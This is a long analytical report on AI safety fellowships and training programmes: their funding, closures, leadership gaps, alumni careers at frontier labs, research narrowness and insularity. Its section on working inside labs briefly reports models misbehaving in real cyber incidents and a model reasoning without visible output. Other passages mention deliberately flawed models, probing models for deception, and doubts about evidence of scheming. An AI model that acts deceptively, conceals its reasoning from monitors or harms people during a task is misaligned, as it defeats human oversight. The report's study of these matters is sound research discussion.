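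Apart had many donors, but most of them couldn't have prevented the crisis. Foundations and companies readily funded particular research projects, while general support for training depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. A count of funders would therefore have made Apart look safer than it was. When another reader suspected that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support, Apart's leader denied it. Open Philanthropy had given Apart several smaller but very important grants, and had not funded its growth.

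Apart Research kept going and announced that Kran had become chairman and interim chief executive. His main task was to find a successor, and he was also building a for-profit company called Seldon. In a later appeal, Apart Research said it was working at full capacity and couldn't support all the qualified people who applied. It has scheduled its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) for 11–13 December, when participants will try to distinguish AI agents acting on their own from those that people are directing.

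### Refine

Adam Shimi, who had attended AI Safety Camp, founded the Refine programme at Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment. He wanted to produce researchers whose ideas differed radically from existing approaches. Five people took part from August to October 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. They had no individual mentors but received some teaching and a lot of feedback on their ideas.

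Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not radically new ones, and a third was still developing one. The fourth had found a neglected way to help build the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before starting research. Yet all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion.

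Shimi thought Refine had failed partly because it recruited in the wrong places. He had advertised it in online communities that already discussed AI safety, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people able to generate ideas and work alone, and taught everyone the state of the field first.

Zero out of five says little about whether the design could have worked. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new approach, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time:

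0.8⁵ = 0.33

If each participant had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that none would succeed. Even a success rate of one in ten might have been excellent for such an ambitious goal. Shimi had good reason to say that Refine had missed its target, but one small group couldn't show that the target was out of reach.

He had other reasons for not running a second group. MATS and similar programmes had grown since he designed Refine, and he thought most of the people running them were better at it than he was. He also led a research team at Conjecture, Refine's host, and preferred that work, which he considered more neglected.

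### Arkose and AI Safety Support

Arkose offered one-to-one calls to professors, engineers and other experienced machine-learning professionals who were new to AI safety. Vael Gates founded it and later became head of community at FAR.AI, while remaining an adviser to Arkose. Arkose named Victoria Brook its new executive director. Between December 2023 and June 2025 its staff held calls with 311 people, more than half of whom they found by emailing people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences.

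Shortly before it closed, Arkose said it needed $200,000 to continue for another year, during which it expected to hold 300 to 800 more calls. Several funders had told it that it narrowly missed their standard. It was open to small donations only if they added up to enough to keep it running. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing. It had applied to every major funder of this kind of work and received little or no feedback. Its leaders chose to stop rather than make large changes to attract funders with so little time left.

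Arkose reported that 78% of the professionals said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. However, Arkose received feedback from only 52% of them. If the call made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the share falls to about 41%:

0.52 × 0.78 = 0.41

People gave this feedback right after talking to someone friendly and helpful, so it may be generous. Arkose shared some of its evidence only privately with interested donors, and outsiders can't tell whether funders doubted its results or just preferred other projects.

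AI Safety Support helped people trying to enter the field. It handled grant money for independent researchers and offered free health coaching, a newsletter and an online discussion group. One admirer valued it as a friendly first contact for people with no connections. Its leader called the end of these services a pause. In its closing announcement, the organisation said lack of money was one reason, but not the only one, and turned down new offers of funding.

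A commenter on the AI Safety Support announcement thought money was the whole explanation, but added that people who don't get paid tend to leave and that it is hard to start again afterwards. This may reconcile the two accounts, because a shortage of money can wear down a leader until money alone is no longer enough to keep them.

The Australian charity behind AI Safety Support stopped offering its own services to newcomers but continued to support other projects, including MATS, the field's largest fellowship. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* records that the charity received Open Philanthropy's $2.3 million for MATS's winter 2024–25 projects.

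### Gaps in leadership

Almost all of these programmes changed leaders, and some coped much better than others. MATS found a leader who had been one of its first participants and already knew its weaknesses. When Linsefors left AI Safety Camp, it found someone for the technical projects but was still looking for a third organiser a year later. Arkose closed about a year after its founder handed over to Brook, though its funding problems are enough to explain the closure.

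Large organisations also struggle to fill these posts. In 2026 the research centre Constellation was looking for a chief executive to set its strategy. Bergal thought the choice would matter a great deal, and she offered up to 20 calls to people unsure about applying for this or similar jobs. Constellation was one of her team's largest grantees, so money was probably not the main obstacle.

Few people who could do these jobs well seem to want them. Someone who can judge research, manage staff and persuade donors can usually find a research or policy job. Shimi and Linsefors went back to research, and Kran started a company.

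Starting a programme, by contrast, can be very quick. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The organisers decided to launch it within a week of hearing that they had funding, before they had designed it. In the first two days they received five sign-ups, three of them spam, but they soon had 30 participants and were turning people away. It is too early to know whether any useful organisation will result. Unlike this team, AI Safety Camp's organisers had to raise money for an established programme while working unpaid.

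### Why programmes end

The endings and near-endings fall into several groups, although the reasons overlap.

| Main reason | Case | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money | Arkose; almost AI Safety Camp and Apart | Funders mostly didn't explain their decisions |
| Leader stepped down | AI Safety Support | Money was part of the reason |
| Goal not met | Refine | Its founder also preferred other work |
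| Obstruction by a host | None of these cases | Hosts may still slow a programme without ending it |
| Harm or scandal | None of these cases | FTX's fraud damaged AI Safety Camp from outside |
| Work passed to others | Open Philanthropy's grants to university groups | The work continued at Kairos |

Lack of money was the most common threat, but it had different causes. AI Safety Camp had lost access to money it had already received, and some potential funders disliked its projects or one of its organisers. Apart had expected its income to keep growing. Arkose narrowly missed several funders' standards. A donor could have kept all three open, but some of these problems, though not all, would have returned the following year.

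Refine is the only one of these programmes whose founder judged it against a demanding goal and publicly reported that it had failed. Shimi, the founder, could be frank because he had another job and wasn't seeking funding for a second round. An organiser whose salary depends on further funding has a strong reason to describe the same results more favourably.

The table lists no scandals, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare. An organisation that closes after a serious complaint may not say why, on legal advice or to protect the people involved. It may also give a lack of money as the reason, which could be true if donors stopped giving after hearing about the complaint.

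None of the training programmes clearly closed because it had finished its job. Refine comes closest, since Shimi thought that MATS and PIBBSS had come to meet much of the need that led him to start it. Open Philanthropy's university grants are a clearer example, but they were a funding scheme, not a training programme. Planned endings may be rare because staff depend on the work for their income, and because the field keeps growing, so an organisation that has met its first goal can usually find another.

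### Similar programmes that ended differently

AI Safety Camp and SPAR have similar formats, but the camp has struggled to raise $58,000, while Kairos has $50 million for SPAR and its other work. One possible reason is that funders can judge a SPAR project partly by its mentor. The camp's project leads are often unknown to funders, who have to trust the camp's judgement in choosing them. It may also help that Kairos supports university groups, which Coefficient particularly values, and had no public quarrel with its main funder.

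The difference in funding doesn't show that SPAR is better at bringing people into the field. Kairos hasn't published a conversion rate to compare with Arb's estimate for the camp, and nobody has compared outcomes for similar applicants to the two programmes, so the camp could be as good or better per dollar.

Refine and MATS both tried to produce alignment researchers in 2022, but they made opposite choices about supervision. A participant in the MATS pilot, commenting on Shimi's retrospective, remembered the pilot as fairly open-ended and more focused on a variety of ideas than later rounds. MATS then moved towards apprenticeship, in which a newcomer can begin with a problem that a mentor already understands. Refine asked people to find their own direction within three months, which is much harder and gave funders and employers less to judge along the way.

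Like Refine, PIBBSS looked for unfamiliar ideas, but unlike Refine it gave participants mentors. For three months in 2022, it paired alignment researchers with people who had graduate-level research experience in subjects such as ecology, law and brain science. Shimi thought it had recruited a more varied group than Refine, though it too had trouble attracting social scientists. Its participants already knew how to do research in their own subjects, so they needed to learn only about AI safety. PIBBSS therefore seems better designed, but the comparison rests on one group from each programme and mostly on one founder's opinion.

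Arkose and AI Safety Camp had similar financial needs, yet only the camp survived. The camp could remove stipends, reduce support for teams and let volunteer project leads do most of the work. Arkose mainly provided calls with its staff, so halving their paid hours would probably have roughly halved the number of calls. It set a minimum budget and closed when it couldn't raise that much. The camp's minimum was lower partly because its organisers were willing to work unpaid, which kept the programme going but helped wear them out. Survival in this case is better evidence of how cheaply a programme can run than of how much good it does.

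### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that didn't. Suppose 40 new programmes expand as fast as they can and 40 grow cautiously. Thirty of the fast programmes run out of money, and the other ten become the largest in the field. Of the cautious programmes, 25 survive and stay small. The survival rate is 25% for fast programmes and about 63% for cautious ones, but someone who studied only the ten largest would find that they had all expanded quickly, and might advise a new founder to do the same.

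The outcomes of the real cases are also a poor guide to whether growing was a good decision, because they may have depended on funders. MATS doubled in three years and Kairos took on several new programmes within two, and both now look ambitious. Apart, whose budget grew by no more than 50% in a year, nearly closed and now regrets growing when it did. Apart's growth might have looked just as wise if the Long-Term Future Fund had had more money in 2025, and MATS's leaders might have been writing about their mistakes if Coefficient had changed its priorities.

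Adding some failures is not enough to correct this bias, because the closed programmes described here are those whose leaders chose to write about them. People who found the experience painful or embarrassing may have stayed silent, and many small courses and student groups disappear without an announcement. A better sample would start with every programme founded in a given year and follow them all. Old grant records and application pages would be a useful start, though they would miss programmes that never had a grant or a website.

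Closure is also a poor measure of whether a programme did good. Kidd met many of his future colleagues at Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk. Another participant left convinced that AI safety was very important and later joined 80,000 Hours to make videos about it. Counting only the programmes still running today would leave out Icecone's contribution to both careers, though both men also had other influences.

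Arkose may also have been good value. Suppose it had received its $200,000 and held 300 to 800 calls, and that 41% of them had brought forward a professional's work on safety by one month. That would have added 10 to 27 years of work, at roughly $7,000 to $20,000 per extra year. One month may be too optimistic for a typical call, because Arkose considered an acceleration of one to three months a great outcome. Many of these people would also have worked on safety only part-time. If those calls had brought forward an average of one day of full-time work instead of a month, each extra year would have cost about 20 times as much.

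Funders who rejected Arkose could have thought that its calls helped people but that another $200,000 for MATS would help more. In that case, Arkose closed because of strong competition for money, even though its work may have been worth more than it cost. A programme with a single loyal donor may never face that competition and can continue for years with weaker results.

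## Evidence on unwanted effects: company hiring, narrow research and insularity

A training programme can do more harm than good even if it is popular and well funded and its alumni succeed. Critics say that these programmes supply staff to the companies that create the risk, steer newcomers towards a few subjects and methods, and draw them into a closed community.

### Alumni who work for frontier labs

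After publishing *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay told a reader that about 30 of the fellows in the dataset, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The reader had called the number of such fellows the biggest unanswered question about fellowships, and also wanted to know which companies they worked for and what jobs they did. Clay gave no breakdown but offered to look again.

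Not everyone in that 4.5% makes AI more powerful, since labs also employ lawyers, recruiters and security staff. But Clay found only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has moved to a product team may have less reason to mention it. If Clay found half of all alumni and the other half were twice as likely to hold such jobs, the true share would be nearly 7%.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, three people said they worked on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another did "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. Only the first is a clear example of what the critics fear. MATS had originally listed five people, but removed two who had not finished the programme in the period it was studying. Two of the remaining three replied late. Counting all three puts the share working on capabilities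 at about 4%, which is slightly too high because it leaves out any late replies from other alumni.

These shares look small compared with the 80% of fellows who, by Clay's rough estimate, still work in AI safety. If fellowships changed both groups' careers equally often, they would do net harm only if the average person in a non-safety role did more than about 18 times as much harm as the average safety worker did good.

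That calculation counts safety staff at frontier labs as a benefit. MATS does the same when it names Anthropic, alongside MIRI, as one of the "alignment organizations" its alumni join. Some critics would count those staff as a harm. Suppose that, of every 80 alumni working in safety, 20 are at frontier labs and help the companies compete more than they make AI safer. Then 24.5 people count against the fellowships and 60 count for them, and the ratio falls from 18 to about 2.4. The 20 is invented, but the example shows that the result depends far more on how one judges safety jobs at labs than on the 4.5%.

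### Whether safety staff should work inside the companies

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026) is an open letter from Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, to researchers he trained and others who built on his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that American companies must stay ahead of China, and each company's belief that only it would use very powerful AI responsibly. He also said he had played down the risks for years because he loved his work, and asked his readers to consider whether they were doing the same.

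Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes all frontier companies to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. If that is right, supplying the companies with more careful staff won't solve the problem, because the pressure would remain whoever worked there.

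The main argument for staying is access to information and resources, and Bengio accepts that insiders have far more of both than the public. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that his team at Anthropic inspected a model's internal activity to find out why it misbehaved, including in cyber incidents that affected real people and systems. He also reports that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Outsiders who can read only a model's answers will miss more as models do more of this.

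People who stay also cite who might replace them. One respondent to the MATS survey was about to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately flawed models to study them. The respondent hoped the results would influence safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, and also wanted experience and savings. If the respondent had refused, Anthropic would probably have hired someone else, who might have cared less about safety. The 4.5% is also less alarming because a company that pays well can usually replace one capable engineer with another.

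But what insiders learn helps other people only if the company lets them share it. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before release. Most of their comments were about how a paper would come across, and researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. Access also varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

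Leaving a company doesn't end a researcher's dependence on it either. An evaluator like Benton can criticise a company more freely than its employees can, but still needs its permission to see internal information. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's 2026 study of the company's progress.

Bengio has an interest in the outcome, because he wants people to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. That money also makes his advice more practical, since people can leave only if there are jobs elsewhere.

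His advice would be harder for training programmes to follow than for individual researchers. A fellowship that refused to work with frontier labs would lose many experienced mentors, who are already scarce. It might place fewer people at Anthropic, but it would also supply fewer to LawZero and METR. Without evidence of how much safety staff change the companies' decisions, a programme can't tell whether that would be worthwhile. It could at least report how many alumni work at each company and on which teams, so that donors with different views could judge for themselves.

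#### Fellowships run by companies

The case for working inside a lab is weakest for company-run fellowships. Anthropic's fellows mostly don't use its internal systems, so they get little of the access that might justify working there. More than a third of them later join the company's safety staff, which on Bengio's view is a harm rather than a benefit.

Independent fellowships can also serve as recruitment for AI companies. Some people trained by MATS go on to work at Anthropic, and philanthropists help pay for that training, whereas a company that runs its own fellowship pays for its own recruitment.

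Newcomers may hardly notice whether an AI company runs a programme. A directory by cleverhack lists routes into "frontier AI and AI safety research" together. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how ready applicants should be, and puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's in the highest group, with MATS and Astra. The grid was filled in using Claude, Anthropic's own model, and the text calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". They are a poor guide to quality, but they suggest people see a company fellowship as a normal next step for a strong applicant.

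### Whether programmes narrow research

The second criticism concerns what participants learn to study. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026, Garg labelled projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. He had read many mentor lists while applying to AI safety programmes, mostly without success. He regarded each project as a bet on what the next researchers should know, and wanted to see which themes the field was betting on.

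Garg's account of the results opens with mechanistic interpretability. Almost three years earlier, MATS had thought its own projects relied too heavily on interpretability. After its winter 2023–24 programme, it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", support mentors in AI governance and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors.

Project counts can mislead because they give a project with one place the same weight as a project with ten. The largest list can also dominate the total. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026, while AI Safety Camp expected no more than 40 that season. Counting tags can overstate the focus on interpretability, because a project can have several tags and some projects use interpretability only as a tool for another purpose. One SPAR project, which examines models' internals for signs of deception, is tagged as alignment, AI control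 and mechanistic interpretability. SPAR also offered projects on other topics, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Programmes may be narrower in the jobs they prepare people for than in their research themes. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* says there is broad consensus that research is not the field's most neglected career, yet almost all entry programmes are aimed at researchers. The forecast that research fellows would far outnumber other trainees in 2026 supports this. GovAI's and IAPS's applied tracks are a small response so far.

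#### What researchers said about methods

In *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues looked at narrowness in research methods rather than topics. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, such as experiments with chatbot users. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued such work more than they practised it.

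The survey also asked how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, from the loss of human skills to human extinction. When a risk was serious and current, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods. Technical researchers also rated these methods higher, but their preference was 0.32 points smaller, so the divide was narrower than the phrase "undervalue human research" suggests. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the other researchers.

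Bo and colleagues describe AI safety fellowships as an effective way to train junior researchers, but one that reflects the field's "methodological insularity". They recommend adding tracks for research with people, or funding similar fellowships in other disciplines. They mention insularity among their recommendations, and didn't compare fellows with non-fellows. Their evidence is interviewees' accounts of supervisors. Some had mentors who opposed working with human subjects, and one doctoral student described trying to "shoehorn" in the questions that mattered while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Most of these interviewees were at universities, so the problem may have begun in academia and spread to fellowships.

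Practical obstacles may explain more than mentors' attitudes do. Survey respondents ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by money and access to participants. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another could not run a study that would have cost $300,000. Non-profits and companies also often lack a formal ethics review process. A fellow with 12 weeks and a $24,000 computing budget would therefore struggle to finish a large study of people, even with an enthusiastic mentor. One non-profit's policy manager got around the lack of ethics review by funding fellowships for students at universities, which already have ethics boards.

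Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, so their respondents were not a random sample of the field. About 71% worked in academia, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already sympathetic to research with people. Bo and colleagues all do such research themselves. They argue that the true divide is likely to be larger because sceptics were less likely to take part.

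#### Why a narrow start may help

Mentors can best teach what they know. *Team Shard*, MATS's description of one research stream, tells applicants that the mentors will discuss project ideas with them but expect them to work out most things alone between meetings. A newcomer can do that more easily on a problem the mentor already understands. Refine's participants, who had no individual mentors, found no radically new directions, though the group was too small to prove much.

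Other programmes give people more freedom. According to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026), fellows carry out a research project "of their choice". PIBBSS recruits people from other disciplines, but the main results of its 2024 fellowship included advances in mechanistic interpretability. PIBBSS reports that a mentor called one of these "a 70th percentile paper" in that subject. The newcomers may have moved towards work the field already rewarded, or they may have had something to add to it from their own disciplines.

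People who start in a narrow subject risk seeing it lose favour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models to problems with a more direct effect on safety. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to explain fully how neural networks work to research likely to help within about 6 to 18 months. Someone who trained for the older agenda in 2023 would have seen two of the main employers change direction within three years.

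Those people's skills are still useful, because both teams need people who can examine the inside of a model. Lindsey thinks the need has become more urgent. Mentors from these teams can also bring new priorities to the next group of fellows within months, much faster than a university could change a degree. But the system deals badly with mistakes that all the senior people share. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, more mentors from the same organisations would only spread the mistake.

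### Whether the community is closed

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the AI safety community in a 2024 ethnography in the journal *First Monday*. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

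Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might find the field through a forum, read forecasts that powerful AI is close, choose a research subject that seems urgent as a result, and enter a competition that rewards work on it. At each step, the student meets people who share the same assumptions. They also found that communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and risks of human extinction had merged into one. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps the community's ideas influential despite outside criticism. The community also survived the loss of FTX's money.

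The ethnography begins with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and later takes a job building language models. Marius Hobbhahn and others described very similar paths of their own to Asya Bergal. Insiders and critics therefore largely agree about how people enter the field, but disagree about whether recruits are discovering a serious problem or learning to see the world as their new friends do.

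Career records can't help resolve that. They can show that someone went from a student group to a fellowship and then a lab, but not what the person came to believe along the way or which objections they never heard. An ethnographer can trace an idea from a forum post to a research agenda. Interviews can reveal that a student hid an interest from a supervisor, which no publication list would show.

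But a close study of a community's central institutions can't show how much of the field belongs to that community. Counts of papers suggest that this share is shrinking. Of the 2026 conference papers on safety that researchers could search, about five in six had no visible link to the field's known organisations and funders. Some of the people who wrote them may still read the community's forums, which the count would miss. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth, so their work can't establish that AI safety is more closed than other specialities.

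Few people in the community seem to have responded to the ethnography in detail. When someone posted its abstract on a forum that many of them use, the short discussion was about how hard it was to read. Researchers elsewhere have paid it more attention. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier version when they warn that thinking in AI safety could become too uniform.

#### Speed and outside scrutiny

Transformer reached a similar conclusion through interviews. It criticised how closely funders and researchers are connected, and disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the San Francisco area and London share offices, friends and sometimes homes, and the same few donors pay for much of their training. Transformer also described a paper by researchers who worry that a small group of overlapping authors may read too much into signs that AI systems are scheming.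 They compare this with research 50 years ago in which scientists saw the language abilities they hoped to find in apes.

Insiders answer that a close community works faster. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a research team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers from the internet but can simply message people he knows. Hobbhahn said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the pace of frontier AI. Relying on personal contacts saves time for the person making the decision, but it disadvantages capable strangers who never get a reply and everyone who relies on research that only the author's friends have checked.

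A little direct evidence suggests that outside checking of alignment research is rare. Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Nine did discuss their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, which may also lack such checks.

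Academics and people in AI safety distrust each other. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed work on alignment as "very fringe". Someone interviewed by Bo and colleagues suspected that people in AI safety are prejudiced against traditional academia because they think little good safety research has come from it. More contact may be reducing this distrust, since safety is now a popular subject for computer science students.

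#### Who applies and who gets in

Many more people now apply to MATS, but that doesn't show whether those without connections have a fair chance of getting in. Transformer reports that applications grew about 20-fold in three years, while MATS's own figures show a fivefold rise between summer 2023 and summer 2026. The larger estimate probably starts from an earlier round.

Only about one in eight alumni in Clay's dataset had done another fellowship first, which suggests that most fellows don't come through other fellowships. But the dataset probably omits some earlier programmes, and it doesn't show who had belonged to a student group or effective altruism club. Lacking an advanced degree is not much of a barrier either. In the 2024 MATS survey, 40% of respondents had no degree above a bachelor's and only 20% had a PhD.

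Familiarity with the field also seems to help applicants. In MATS's summer 2026 round, returning applicants did better than new ones, though they may have improved since they last applied, or the keenest and strongest may be more likely to reapply. MATS's scoring formula also favours people whose research is already close to AI safety.

References could also favour insiders, although applicants don't need famous ones. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an applicant whose references came from a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had supervised a paper on another subject. An application reviewer at MATS or Anthropic might still give more weight to a colleague's recommendation than to a stranger's.

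A programme could easily test whether connections affect who it admits. MATS already hides fellows' names from the people who assess their research for the extension. It could do the same for a random sample of first applications, removing names, referees and previous programmes before mentors rank them. If applicants without connections did much better in that sample than in the rest, MATS would know that it had been rejecting some of them because they lacked connections.
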